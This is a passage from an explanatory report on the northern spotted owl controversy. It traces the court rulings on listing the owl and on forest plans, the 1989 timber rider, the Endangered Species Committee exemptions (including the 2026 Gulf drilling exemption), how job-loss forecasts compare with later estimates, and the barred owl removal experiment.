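Zilly compared the experts' opinions with the Service's decision not to list the owl, found that they conflicted, and looked for an explanation. He did not need to decide how fast the population was shrinking. The Service could in principle have refused again with better reasons, but it announced in April 1989 that it would list the owl as threatened and did so in June 1990.

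Swedlow thinks accounts of the litigation have exaggerated how much the experts agreed. Stahl and Victor Sher, a lawyer who led the Fund's owl cases, later wrote that every expert who gave an opinion had seen a real and immediate threat to the owl. Swedlow calls this flatly false, because some scientists thought the models and surveys were too flawed to support a listing decision. Some of the experts' opinions were also not fully independent, since Lande had drawn on Shaffer's work and Shaffer had favorably reviewed Lande's draft at Stahl's request.

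Those are good reasons to be cautious about how certain the science was, but they do little to defend the Service's decision. Skeptical experts could have helped the Service only if it had relied on them in its decision and explained why it found them more convincing than Shaffer.

In 1989 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the Service had handled the petition. According to Hungerford, the auditors found that managers had altered the substance of the evidence in the Service's study team report after other scientists had reviewed it. The managers wanted to keep the owl off the list for reasons unrelated to biology, which the Endangered Species Act did not allow. The audit appeared after Zilly's ruling, but it offers one explanation for the gap he had noticed between the evidence and the decision.

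Listing also required the Service to consider critical habitat, which it put off until Zilly ordered it to act in 1991. It first proposed 11.6 million acres and settled on 6.9 million in 1992. Opponents of owl protection also used the rules on environmental studies to challenge the designation. Another federal judge, Michael Hogan, ruled in their favor, holding that the Service had to analyze how the designation would affect other species and people.

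### 1989: Boyce against the modelers

The case against the Bureau of Land Management produced the most direct argument about the models. The bureau had completed its timber plans in western Oregon between 1979 and 1983. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must supplement an old environmental impact statement if significant new information emerges. The Fund argued that Lande's paper, the Audubon panel's report and several government studies were such information. The bureau had reviewed this material in April 1987 and judged it too preliminary.

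Frye first dismissed the suit because Congress had temporarily barred challenges to the bureau's plans based on new information. The Ninth Circuit reversed her in January 1989 and added that it was no secret that "the northern spotted owl disappears when its habitat is destroyed by logging". Swedlow objects that Frye had not yet made any findings about the owl, and that appeals courts are supposed to leave the facts to trial courts. His complaint is fair, because although the statement may have been true of owls in a particular clearcut, the experts disagreed about how much logging the whole population could survive.

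Frye then heard evidence on the science. The zoologist Gordon Orians, the owl researcher Alan Franklin and Lande testified for the environmental groups, several of the bureau's biologists for the government, and Boyce for the timber industry.

Orians said the best analyses showed that owls find it harder to replace themselves as their habitat becomes more fragmented. Boyce replied that Orians was describing assumptions modelers had built into their equations. In the models, young owls in fragmented forest die more often and have more trouble finding vacant territories. Boyce knew of no field data showing that fragmentation had these effects on spotted owls or any other bird. He also thought there was no reliable evidence that the owl population was declining. Loggers had destroyed about 1.5 percent of nest sites a year, but nobody knew what had happened to the owls that used them.

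Boyce had identified a real weakness. Lande's formula is based on an assumption about how owls search for territories, so it cannot also be evidence for that assumption. But Boyce's criticism did not show that the owls were safe. Radio-tracking had already established that young owls travel long distances to find territories, and clearing most of the forest had probably made their search harder.

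In May 1989 Frye concluded that the bureau had acted arbitrarily in refusing to update its study, but she again dismissed the claim because of Congress's restriction. She based her conclusion mainly on the bureau's own reports, not on Lande's model. The industry had asked for time to investigate the accuracy of his 1985 paper, and she answered that she had not relied on it "in any material way".

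The bureau's biologists expressed many doubts in those reports. They estimated that owls were declining by 1 to 4 percent a year, depending on the state, but called the data weak. They reported that nearly all the young owls in their studies had died, but conceded that they had lost track of many birds and that the radio transmitters might have killed some. They still concluded that the loss and fragmentation of old forest seemed to be the main causes of the owl's decline, and in their last report they gave the same reasons as Orians and Lande.

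The modelers' ideas therefore reached Frye indirectly, through documents the bureau could hardly disown. This made it much harder for Boyce to change the result. Even if he persuaded a judge that Lande's assumptions lacked evidence, the bureau would still have to explain why it had set aside its own biologists' conclusions.

Swedlow thinks Boyce's testimony alone should have led to a full trial. Frye was considering summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial only if the parties have no genuine dispute about an important fact. The parties plainly disagreed about whether fragmentation harmed owls and whether the population was falling. Frye could avoid a trial only if the outcome did not depend on who was right.

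The case returned to Frye in 1992, after the restriction had expired. The bureau now admitted that some responsible experts thought its owl strategy inadequate, but it cited others who disagreed. One was Jack Ward Thomas, who had led the Interagency Scientific Committee in 1990. The bureau said his testimony contradicted the idea that it had to adopt the committee's plan at once to save the owl. Frye replied that it was not her job "to evaluate or discount the opinions of responsible experts". The bureau had to do that itself, in a public document open to comment. She barred timber sales in suitable owl habitat until it did.

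Swedlow accuses Frye of changing the subject, arguing that she first had to decide whether the new information was significant enough to require a study. Hungerford says instead that, under a 1989 Supreme Court decision, the agency makes that judgment and the court checks whether it has considered the information carefully. On that view, Frye was right not to choose between the experts. But she was not entirely neutral, because she called the new information "probably accurate".

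The law gave the environmental groups an advantage in such disputes. Boyce's main point was that nobody knew what logging was doing to the owls. That uncertainty is a reason for scientists to withhold judgment, but it is also a reason under the National Environmental Policy Act to investigate before selling the trees. Showing that the effects were unknown therefore helped the plaintiffs nearly as much as showing harm.

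The Ninth Circuit upheld Frye in July 1993. It said the scientific evidence available by 1987 had raised "serious doubts" about whether the owl could survive the planned logging. Swedlow goes too far in calling this evidence nonexistent. The bureau's own employees had written some of the documents, although many of the documents reported opinions and models rather than long-term observations.

### 1991: an injunction against a missing plan

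The case before Dwyer concerned the Forest Service's viability rule, a 1982 regulation that required the agency to maintain viable populations of native vertebrates in national forests. In 1989 environmental groups and the timber industry both challenged the agency's 1988 plan, for opposite reasons. Dwyer temporarily blocked more than 140 timber sales that March, expecting to decide the case within weeks.

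The case took two years, mostly because of delays that Dwyer (1991) details in *Seattle Audubon Soc. v. Evans*. In May 1989 the Forest Service asked for a pause to confer with the Fish and Wildlife Service and promised interim measures for the owl within 30 days. It never presented them, and in August it asked instead to go ahead with 11 of the blocked sales. Congress then passed a temporary law that required large timber sales but also told the Forest Service to have a revised owl plan in effect by September 30, 1990.

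The Forest Service missed that deadline too. In October it withdrew its old plan and promised that its logging would follow the strategy of Thomas's committee. But it did not adopt the strategy through the required planning process or publish an environmental impact statement on it. In March 1991 Dwyer ruled that this was unlawful.

That ruling required almost no biology, because the Forest Service had no plan for Dwyer to evaluate and so no expert judgment for him to defer to. He observed that this was "not the usual situation in which the court reviews an administrative decision".

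Biology mattered more when Dwyer had to decide what logging to allow until the Forest Service adopted a lawful plan. The environmental groups wanted no more timber sales in owl habitat until then. The agency and the timber industry wanted him to allow sales that followed the committee's strategy. Dwyer heard evidence and argument from April 30 to May 9, and on May 23 he sided with the environmental groups. According to *Seattle Audubon Soc'y v. Evans* (1991), a summary from the legal reporting service ELR, his order gave the Forest Service until March 5, 1992 to comply with the forest planning law.

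Dwyer insisted that the Forest Service go through the legal process of adopting a plan. A judge who simply wanted scientists to set policy might have accepted the agency's offer, because the committee's strategy was then the most respected scientific plan for the owl. Dwyer did not treat the economic cost as decisive, and wrote that "the mightiest economy on earth" could afford to preserve its old forests for a short time while it decided how to manage them.

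The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in December 1991. The Forest Service had argued that once the owl was listed as threatened, the agency only had to comply with the Endangered Species Act. The court disagreed, so the viability rule still applied. The court also rejected the environmental groups' argument that a law against killing migratory birds prohibited logging the owl's habitat, as Dwyer and Frye had done.

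Also in 1991, another federal judge halted timber sales planned by the Bureau of Land Management because it had not consulted the Fish and Wildlife Service about their effect on the owl. The Ninth Circuit agreed the next year that the bureau had to consult. That duty did not depend on what a population model might predict, so the case concerned only procedure.

### 1992: new survival data and other species

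The Forest Service formally adopted the committee's strategy in March 1992. The environmental groups sued again, and on May 28 Dwyer found the agency's environmental impact statement inadequate in three ways.

Dwyer's first reason for ruling against the Forest Service was that its assessment of the owl's prospects was out of date. The agency had said that the assessment would no longer hold if the Bureau of Land Management rejected the owl conservation strategy or if a federal committee exempted timber sales from the Endangered Species Act. Both had happened by the time of the ruling, so Dwyer did not have to estimate the effect on the owl himself.

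The second was new evidence about survival. The biologists David Anderson and Kenneth Burnham combined banding data from several study areas and found a faster decline than previous researchers had. In January 1992 Anderson told the committee considering the exemptions that the decline was accelerating and raised serious questions about the 1990 strategy. A Forest Service employee, whom Hungerford identifies as Dr. O'Halloran, agreed in an internal memorandum on February 1 that the new information cast doubt on the agency's viability rating. The Forest Service adopted its plan the next month without adequately addressing the new evidence.

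Under Dwyer's ruling, the Forest Service could have rejected Anderson and Burnham's findings by explaining why they were unreliable or unimportant, but it could not simply declare that they made no difference. Dwyer did not rule that the findings were right. As in the 1988 case, one of the agency's own employees had raised the problem.

A team of scientists working for the Forest Service later examined Anderson and Burnham's new analysis. Swedlow reports that in 1993 the team concluded that the analysis had probably overstated the owl's decline and that the 1990 strategy still protected the owl adequately. Some of the bias may have come from young owls that left the study areas alive. The team's conclusion does not make Dwyer's 1992 ruling wrong, because he had found that a reasoned response to the analysis was missing.

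The third problem was that the Forest Service had given its chosen plan only a low to medium-low probability of maintaining viable populations of other old-forest animals. According to ELR's *Seattle Audubon Soc'y v. Moseley* (1992), Dwyer reasoned in his July injunction that saving the indicator species while wiping out other vertebrates would defeat the purpose of having an indicator.

Dwyer did not require the Forest Service to do a viability analysis for every species, and told it to use common sense and its own expertise. But it could not adopt a plan that it knew or believed would probably eliminate other native vertebrates from a planning area. On the owl, the parties disagreed about whether the agency needed a new full-scale statistical study. Dwyer said that if it chose not to do one, it must explain why the study was unnecessary or impractical.

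In the July ruling, Dwyer also found that the owl was probably in greater danger than before, which helped to justify stopping timber sales again. He didn't need that finding to rule the environmental impact statement inadequate, but he needed some view of the owl's condition to weigh the harm from further logging against the harm to mills and loggers.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in July 1993. The court said the Forest Service could not ignore "reputable scientific criticisms" of the committee's strategy, even though experts had once treated that strategy as a model.

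### 1994: the forest plan survives

The Clinton administration knew of these rulings when it prepared the Northwest Forest Plan. Its scientists assessed many species besides the owl, and both timber agencies adopted the plan. ELR's *Seattle Audubon Soc'y v. Lyons* (1994) reports that on June 6, 1994, Dwyer dissolved the 1992 injunction. Timber sales could resume, but he still had to decide whether the new plan was lawful.

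Some environmental groups wanted more analysis and a ban on nearly all timber sales until it was done. The timber industry argued that the agencies had no authority to manage whole ecosystems in this way. The Department of Justice defended the plan as managing an entire ecosystem for people, their jobs and all the old forest's species, and stressed how closely the agencies had cooperated.

On December 21, 1994, Dwyer rejected the challenges from both sides in *Seattle Audubon Soc. v. Lyons*, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. He wrote that the question was whether the agencies had stayed within the law, not "whether the court would write the same plan", and he found that they had. The Ninth Circuit affirmed his decision in 1996.

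Judge Dwyer, who had twice ruled for the environmental groups, accepted the plan while scientists still disagreed about it. Lande, whose model the groups had used to start their campaign, had warned a year earlier that the plan would not prevent the owl's extinction. According to Blumm and colleagues, Dwyer found that the government's environmental impact statement "adequately discloses the risks and confronts the criticisms". He also warned that the agencies would have to monitor the owls carefully and that new information might require them to reduce or stop timber sales.

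Comparing this decision with the one in 1992 helps show what Dwyer required. Both times, qualified scientists disagreed about whether the government's plan would save the owl. Dwyer ruled against the Forest Service in 1992, when its analysis left out an important part of that disagreement, and for the agencies in 1994, when they discussed the disagreement and explained their choice. The later plan also protected much more forest and more species, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of better reasoning from that of a more cautious policy.

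Dwyer went further than he needed to in one respect. The two cabinet secretaries had said that their plan offered the most timber of any alternative likely to satisfy existing laws and policies. Dwyer restated this as "any more logging sales than the plan contemplates would probably violate the laws". But the secretaries had compared the plan only with the other alternatives they studied. Someone might have designed another plan that protected wildlife equally well and yielded more timber, and Dwyer had no such plan before him.

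### Judges, scientists and the choice of policy

Swedlow argues that judges and scientists were the "most consequential policymakers" in the dispute. In his view, environmental lawyers and sympathetic judges turned thin data and untested theories into accepted facts, then interpreted the law in new ways to require a change in forest policy. *Reason for Hope?* (2018) also treats the injunctions as policymaking and presents them as evidence against Gerald Rosenberg's theory in *The Hollow Hope* that American courts have little power to change policy.

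The injunctions stopped most federal timber sales in the owl's range, and the government produced a very different forest plan to get the injunctions lifted. In the main rulings against the agencies, the judges found an unexplained decision, a missing plan or an incomplete study. The environmental groups lost when the law did not support them, as with the migratory bird claim, and when the government finally explained its reasoning. So although the injunctions changed policy, that does not establish that the judges chose the policy because they had accepted one group's science.

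Swedlow's case is stronger on the choice of remedy. After finding that an agency had broken the law, a judge still had to decide whether to stop all sales or only some. Frye and Dwyer both concluded that more logging would probably harm the owl, and both stopped sales while scientists still disagreed about how great the danger was. Ninth Circuit precedent gave them reason to do so, because it treated environmental damage as often permanent and therefore usually favored an injunction. A judge who found Boyce convincing might still have allowed more logging in the meantime.

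Swedlow also says that Dwyer invented a duty to protect "biological communities", which no agency could have known it had. This is only partly convincing for the national forests. The 1976 planning law called for a diversity of plant and animal communities, and the viability rule covered native vertebrates, not just threatened species. The Forest Service could reasonably have disagreed about how far those duties went, but it should have known that saving the owl alone might not be enough. Swedlow's criticism is stronger for the Bureau of Land Management, which the viability rule did not cover. He says Dwyer extended the requirement to the bureau's land in 1994, although by then the bureau had accepted the joint plan.

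Scientists had also influenced the law before any of these cases began. Swedlow describes how biologists inside the Forest Service used ideas from the new field of conservation biology to help write the viability rule, including its requirement that populations be well distributed. Managers had hoped that the old forest already protected in wilderness areas would be enough for the owl, but the requirement ruled that out. Swedlow calls the rule a kind of insurance policy for the biologists, since outsiders could sue the agency if it failed to meet the biologists' standard. When Dwyer enforced the rule, he was holding the Forest Service to its own regulation, which already contained much of the biologists' policy.

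The Fund's strategy depended on Congress not changing the underlying laws, which it could have done at any time. Stahl recalled that the Fund's side knew by 1985 that it could stop every old-growth timber sale. It waited because it did not think the public was ready to defend the owl if Congress intervened.

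## Congress, the exemption committee and the forecasts of lost jobs

Congress intervened in the fall of 1989, while both timber agencies were in court. It used a rider, a policy provision inside a spending bill, known as Section 318 or the Northwest Timber Compromise. The rider covered the 13 national forests with spotted owls in Washington and Oregon and the Bureau of Land Management's owl forests in western Oregon. It expired on September 30, 1990.

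Under the compromise, the agencies had to offer fixed amounts of timber for sale within the year, but not from the areas they had set aside for owls. Congress also expanded the protected land. In the national forests, each area would cover between 1,250 acres in the Klamath Mountains and 3,200 acres on the Olympic Peninsula. The bureau had to add 12 areas to the 110 it had already agreed to protect.

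Congress then declared that keeping loggers out of these areas was "adequate consideration" for meeting the legal requirements behind the pending lawsuits, which it listed by name and docket number. This made the small areas legally sufficient, but Congress did not find that they would keep the owl alive. It also expressly declined to judge whether the agencies' owl documents were legally or factually adequate. About six months later, Jack Ward Thomas's committee recommended replacing the small areas with much larger reserves.

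Dwyer read the rider as a temporary change in the environmental laws and lifted his injunction, and Frye dismissed the case before her. The environmental groups appealed, relying on *United States v. Klein*, an 1872 precedent. The Ninth Circuit read *Klein* to mean that Congress may not dictate the outcome of a pending case without changing the underlying law, and it struck the provision down in 1990. Dwyer then blocked 16 of the sales that the Forest Service had offered to meet its quota.

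In *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that Congress had changed the law. His example was the ban on killing migratory birds. Before the rider, a judge had to decide whether logging would kill an owl, but under the rider, a sale outside the protected areas met the requirement even if it killed one. Judges still had to decide whether each sale stayed outside those areas, so Congress had not dictated the result. In Thomas's view, Congress had named the lawsuits only to identify the statutes they were based on.

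The new rules applied to little besides the disputes in those lawsuits. The advocacy group Public Citizen argued that such a narrow change should be unconstitutional even if it did amend the law, but the justices declined to consider the argument because nobody had raised it in the lower courts. Blumm, in *Ancient Forests and the Supreme Court*, called the decision a "blank check" for riders. When the Court ruled, this rider had been expired for nearly 18 months, and only the 16 blocked sales were still at stake.

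### The Endangered Species Committee

In 1978, after the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam to save the snail darter, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, which can exempt individual projects from the Endangered Species Act. People often call it the "God Squad" because its decisions can lead to a species' extinction.

An exemption needs five of the committee's seven votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2017). Six votes belong to the secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers. The affected state has the seventh, which several states share if a project crosses state borders.

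To grant an exemption, the committee must find that the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative, is in the public interest, and matters to a region or the nation. The agency must not have committed resources in a way that rules out alternatives. The project's benefits must also clearly outweigh those of alternatives that would conserve the species. Members must therefore compare the project with its alternatives, not just weigh jobs against a species. If the mills could get similar benefits from timber elsewhere, the application should fail.

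The committee decided its first two cases on the same day in January 1979. It unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam. The committee's chairman, Cecil Andrus, said he hated to see the snail darter "get the credit" for stopping an uneconomical project. Congress then exempted the dam through an amendment to a spending bill, which the House accepted by voice vote with little discussion. In the second case, the committee exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, but the parties had already settled their dispute, partly through a $7.5 million fund for whooping crane habitat. Applicants in three later cases withdrew or gave up.

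### The hearing on 44 timber sales

In the owl case, the committee granted its first exemption for a project still in dispute. The Fish and Wildlife Service had found that 52 of the Bureau of Land Management's timber sales planned for 1991, about a third of the total, would jeopardize the owl. In September 1991 the bureau asked the committee to exempt 44 of them. Interior Secretary Manuel Lujan, who oversaw both agencies and chaired the committee, accepted the application the next month.

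The Act requires a formal hearing before an independent administrative law judge, who can take testimony and subpoena records. Fish and Wildlife Service employees who had worked on the original finding could testify but could not advise the committee. During these proceedings, David Anderson warned about the owl's decline.

The committee met on May 14, 1992. Lujan proposed refusing exemptions for 31 of the 44 sales, eleven because they had reasonable alternatives, twelve because they were in critical habitat or in conservation areas under the owl's recovery plan, and eight because they did not matter enough to the region. The committee exempted the remaining 13 by five votes to two, the minimum needed. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency voted no, as did Oregon's representative, Tom Walsh, although the timber was in his state. Walsh's conclusions appear in Greber's *Assessment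 of the BLM Exemption Request* (1992), a study from Oregon State University.

The exemption did the timber industry little good. It covered only the Endangered Species Act, so it did not lift Frye's order against the bureau, which was based on another law. It also gave Dwyer one of his reasons for rejecting the Forest Service's owl plan two weeks later.

Environmental groups challenged the exemption as a political decision, alleging that White House staff had privately contacted committee members while the application was pending. Such contacts, which leave out the other parties to a case, are called ex parte communications. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Portland Audubon Soc'y v. Endangered Species Comm* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that the Administrative Procedure Act governed the committee's proceedings. In an accompanying order, *Portland Audubon Soc. v.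 Oregon Lands Coalition* (1993), the court told the committee to borrow an administrative law judge from a neutral agency and find out what contacts had occurred and what effect they had.

The court had not found that anyone broke the rules. Two months later, under the Clinton administration, the bureau withdrew its exemption request, which made the lawsuit moot. The bureau later dropped the 13 sales from its timber program.

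### The 2026 exemption

The committee next met on March 31, 2026, according to OPB's *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (2026). It unanimously exempted federal offshore oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. E&E News' *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* calls this the broadest exemption the committee has ever considered.

The committee's members relied on a clause that requires them to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. As of 2017, the Defense Department had never used the clause, and the Congressional Research Service thought it unclear whether the committee would need to vote. The Endangered Species Committee (2026) concluded in its order that the usual application requirements and tests did not apply, so nobody had to show that Gulf drilling lacked reasonable alternatives.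 In the owl case, 11 of the timber sales had failed that test.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth based his finding on the risk that lawsuits would halt drilling, though he acknowledged that no halt was imminent. To support his claim that legal uncertainty was disrupting the industry, he cited one trade press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*. The order keeps the existing measures to protect wildlife, but the Harvard program finds it unclear how anyone could enforce them. The affected species include the Rice's whale, and government biologists think only about 50 of these whales remain, according to PBS's *Trump's Endangered Species Committee exempts oil and gas drilling*.

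Several environmental groups sued over the exemption. On November 23, 2026, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., dismissed one of the suits because Congress had assigned such challenges to the appeals courts. *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (2026) reports that it was the third such dismissal that month and that related cases are before the Fifth Circuit. No court has yet decided whether the exemption is lawful.

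### What forecasters expected

The timber industry mainly argued that restrictions on logging would devastate the local economy. Forecasts of the damage varied widely. The table draws on Ferris (2017), *Environmental Regulation and Labor Demand*, and Ferris and Frank (2021), *Labor Market Impacts of Land Protection*.

| Forecast | Jobs lost | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Timber industry | Up to 130,000 | Timber and service jobs |
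| Federal government | 13,000 soon, 28,000 in the long run | Job losses from listing the owl |
| *Time* magazine, using Fish and Wildlife Service estimates | 30,000 | Timber jobs, if federal timber production fell by more than a third |
| Range in a 1999 review by Goodstein | 21,000 to 87,000 | Timber jobs only, over about ten years |

Ferris attributes the spread in the forecasts to different economic assumptions and political views. A basic forecast multiplies the expected drop in the harvest by the number of jobs that each unit of timber supports, then adds jobs in shops and services that depend on timber wages. If a million board feet supports ten timber jobs, and each timber job supports one other, the forecast is 20 lost jobs for every million board feet cut from the harvest. Assuming five timber jobs instead of ten would halve that forecast.

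Forecasts of the jobs lost to the 1990 owl strategy could range from 14,000 to 50,000, depending on the baseline harvest and on whether they counted only timber jobs. In 1991 Johnson and colleagues estimated that the strategy would allow a harvest of 2.0 billion board feet a year. The average in the 1980s was 4.5 billion, and a drop of 2.5 billion from that level gives a forecast loss of 25,000 timber jobs, or 50,000 jobs in all. But the forest plans already in place would have allowed only 3.4 billion. Measured from that level, the drop is 1.4 billion and the forecast loss is 14,000 timber jobs, or 28,000 jobs in all.

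The lower baseline is better for measuring the losses the owl strategy itself caused, because logging would have fallen somewhat anyway. High Country News' *Spotted owl or red herring* reports that federal logging was near record levels just before the 1989 injunctions. Timber companies had cut their own old forest too fast, then pressed the region's politicians to open more federal land.

Multiplier models also assume that employment falls in the same proportion as the harvest. Ferris cites earlier criticism that this assumption ignores substitution, such as a mill finding other logs or making more from each one. The region's total harvest fell by 38 percent between 1988 and 1996. The counties in or near the owl's range had about 114,600 timber jobs before the listing, so a proportional loss would have been about 43,500 jobs.

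The industry's forecast of 130,000 lost jobs was larger than the total number of timber jobs in those counties, so it could have come true only if the losses had spread well beyond the timber industry there.

### What later studies found

Researchers who looked back at the 1990s knew how many timber jobs had disappeared, but they had to estimate how many would have disappeared without the protections for the owl.

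| Study | Comparison | Timber jobs lost to owl protection |
|---|---|---|
| Freudenburg and colleagues, 1998 | Long-term trends in Oregon and Washington | No detectable effect |
| Forest Service, 2006 | Rural and urban counties in the area of the Northwest Forest Plan | 11,400 |
| Ferris, 2017 | Counties with and without critical habitat | 17,600 |
| Ferris, 2017 | The region and other regions, particularly British Columbia | 7,700 |
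| Ferris and Frank, 2021 | Counties near owl habitat and others in the three states | 16,000 |
| Ferris and Frank, 2021 | Counties near owl habitat and the rest of the country | 32,000 |

Freudenburg, Wilson and O'Leary (1998) examined employment in logging and milling back to the 1940s. William Freudenburg, a sociologist, said the steepest losses came between 1947 and 1964, when logging was becoming mechanized and faced few environmental limits. In the Associated Press' *Spotted Owls Not Linked To Loss Of Forest Jobs, Study Finds*, he reported "no statistically believable evidence" that protecting the owl had affected logging jobs. According to High Country News' *Spotted owls vs. jobs*, he said earlier overcutting had closed many mills before federal regulations took effect.

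The long record is useful because it shows that timber towns were losing jobs decades before the owl lawsuits. But Freudenburg's failure to find an effect does not establish that there was none. Statewide totals can hide a loss concentrated in certain counties if jobs grew elsewhere in the state. He also had only a few years of data from after the listing, because he presented his results in early 1997.

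The answer also depends on the trend a researcher assumes would have continued. Ferris and Frank report that timber employment in the owl states was 29.5 percent lower in 2000 than in 1989. An existing decline of 1 percent a year would account for a loss of about 10 percent by 2000, leaving 19 percentage points to owl protections and all other causes. A decline of 3 percent a year would account for 28 percent, leaving almost nothing to attribute to owl protections.

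Ferris and Frank compared counties within 25 kilometers of the owl's range with counties farther away, before and after the 1990 listing, rather than relying on one long trend. In their data, which ran from 1984 to 2000, timber employment in the nearby counties fell by 14 percent relative to the rest of the three states and by 28 percent relative to the rest of the country.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. Mills outside the owl's range may have depended on federal logs from inside it, and if they also cut jobs, the regional comparison understates the loss. It overstates the loss if companies moved their logging to unprotected counties nearby. Ferris notes that her county data may also misplace jobs, because employers report them where they have their offices, which may not be where they log.

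The national comparison avoids most of these local problems, but lumber is sold in a national market. A shortage in the Northwest could raise prices and create timber jobs in other states, which would widen the employment gap between the regions without any further job losses in the owl's range. The national estimate of 32,000 lost jobs is also slightly larger than the Forest Service's count of about 30,000 for all timber jobs lost in the Northwest Forest Plan area during the 1990s. The two figures cover somewhat different places and years, but they suggest that if the national estimate were right, automation and other causes would explain few of the losses.

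Ferris and Frank also found a 23 percent decline relative to Canada's forestry industry, although the effect became large and precisely estimated only after 1993. In Ferris's earlier paper, which used a different comparison group and census data rather than employers' reports, the comparison with other regions had given the smaller of her two estimates instead of the larger. A reasonable reading is that owl protection eliminated between 10,000 and 30,000 timber jobs.

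The federal forecast of 28,000 lost jobs therefore looks fairly good, and the industry's forecast of 130,000 looks far too high. Ferris and Frank's comparison is a little unfair to the industry, because its forecast included service jobs and their estimate of 16,000 to 32,000 did not. But even if 32,000 timber jobs were lost, about three other jobs would have had to disappear with each one for the industry's forecast to be right.

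*Time*'s figure of 30,000 lost jobs was close to the highest later estimate, partly by luck. It assumed that federal timber production would fall by more than a third, but by 1996 the harvest in the region's national forests had fallen by 87 percent. The forecast seems to have greatly underestimated how far logging would fall and greatly overestimated how many jobs would be lost for a given drop in logging.

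Ferris and Frank found no sign that farming, mining, construction or conservation work had absorbed many of the workers who lost their jobs, and only about 2 percent of working-age men left the region. Frank told EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, that the owl was probably one of the worst cases for employment, because the government had protected 40 percent of an industry's resource base. He also said that if logging had continued, the old forests and the jobs that depended on them would probably be gone by now. That seems overstated for the national forests, where the Forest Service's 1988 plan would have left about half the owl habitat standing after a century.

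### Unequal scrutiny

Economic forecasts received much less scrutiny than biological ones during the dispute. Opposing experts attacked the owl models in court, and a Forest Service team reanalyzed Anderson and Burnham's survival estimates within about a year. Judges had little reason to test the job forecasts, because neither the listing decision nor the viability rule depended on economic costs. Judges did weigh economic harm when deciding whether to stop timber sales, but Dwyer thought the country could bear the cost, so he did not need to choose between forecasts of 28,000 and 130,000 lost jobs.

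The exemption committee had to compare the benefits of logging with those of the alternatives, but only for 44 timber sales. The regional forecasts mattered mainly in Congress and the press, where forecasters did not have to defend their job multipliers under oath. Ferris found many studies from around 1990 that predicted job losses, but surprisingly few later studies that measured them. The Forest Service did not publish its own estimate until 16 years after the owl's listing.

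## The barred owl experiment and the decisions since 1994

Loggers cut much less old forest after 1994 than the Northwest Forest Plan allowed, but spotted owls kept declining. In *Range-wide declines of northern spotted owl populations in the Pacific Northwest* (2021), Alan Franklin and colleagues analyzed banding data from 11 study areas together and found that the population was shrinking in every one. By then biologists also suspected that the barred owl, a larger relative from the East, was contributing to the decline.

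### A larger owl from the East

The barred owl lived only in eastern North America until the twentieth century, when it began to spread west. It had reached British Columbia by the 1940s, and Washington, Oregon and northern California by the early 1980s. One explanation is that settlers put out prairie fires and planted trees, which gave forest birds a route across the northern Great Plains. Another is that a warmer climate opened a route through Canada's northern forests. The cause matters because some people who object to killing barred owls regard the spread as a natural change in the bird's range.

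Barred owls live in the same forests as spotted owls and drive them off their territories. Barred owls eat a wider range of prey, so several pairs can fit into the area that one pair of spotted owls would use. They also usually raise more young.

### Why monitoring could not separate the causes

Biologists monitoring spotted owls saw their numbers fall as barred owls spread, but the forest was changing over the same years. Suppose spotted owls decline by 8 percent a year in a heavily logged study area and by 3 percent in one with more old forest. If barred owls occupy 60 percent of the territories in the first area and 20 percent in the second, the difference in decline could come from logging, barred owls or both. An area with much old forest and many barred owls would help separate the two effects. But barred owls came from the north, so they were most numerous in Washington, where the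 climate and forest also differ from California's.

More years of banding could not fully solve this problem. Christie and colleagues divide the error in an estimate into random noise, bias from the statistical model and bias from the study's design. More data reduces the noise, and a better model reduces the model bias, but the design bias remains unless researchers collect the data differently.

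The surveys could also miss spotted owls that were present. Biologists find the owls by imitating their calls and listening for an answer, and spotted owls answer less often when barred owls are nearby. If the share that answers falls from 80 percent to 60 percent, a simple count falls by a quarter even if no owl has died. Mark-recapture models can correct for this because they estimate detection separately from survival. Counts of barred owls were less reliable because crews were calling for spotted owls and often recorded barred owls only when they happened to hear or see them.

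### The 2008 recovery plan

The government had to decide how much forest to protect before anyone had separated the effects of habitat loss from those of barred owls. A recovery plan describes what a listed species needs before the Fish and Wildlife Service can take it off the list. The Service's 2007 draft plan for the spotted owl emphasized the threat from barred owls and included an option that did not map fixed reserves.

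Scientific societies that reviewed the draft, including the Society for Conservation Biology and the American Ornithologists' Union, objected that it understated the owl's need for old forest. They did not deny that barred owls were a threat, but they disagreed with the Service about what that meant for protecting forest. Even if barred owls were the main problem, spotted owls might need more forest, because there might not be room for both species if barred owls were taking over much of the remaining habitat.

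The Service issued a final plan in 2008. A federal court sent it back in 2010, and the Service published a revised version in 2011. The revised plan recommended protecting more of the best habitat, including some outside the reserves, and called for an experiment in removing barred owls.

### The removal experiment

The Service approved the experiment in 2013. Wiens, Dugger and colleagues published the results in 2021, in *Invader removal triggers competitive release in a threatened avian predator*. They divided each of five study areas in Washington, Oregon and California into places where crews removed barred owls, mostly by shooting them, and places where crews left the owls alone. The crews removed 2,485 barred owls.

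Biologists had already banded spotted owls in these areas for years, so they could compare each population with its own past and with a nearby population that had gone through the same winters. After the removals began, spotted owls declined by 0.2 percent a year where crews removed barred owls and by 12.1 percent a year where they did not. If those rates continued for ten years, 98 of every 100 spotted owls would remain in the areas with removals and 28 in the areas without.

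Without the untreated areas, analysts could not have told how fast spotted owls in the treated areas would have declined if nobody had removed barred owls. When Christie and colleagues compared study designs on the same data, the designs' margins of error usually overlapped. The main exceptions were before-and-after comparisons without a control group.

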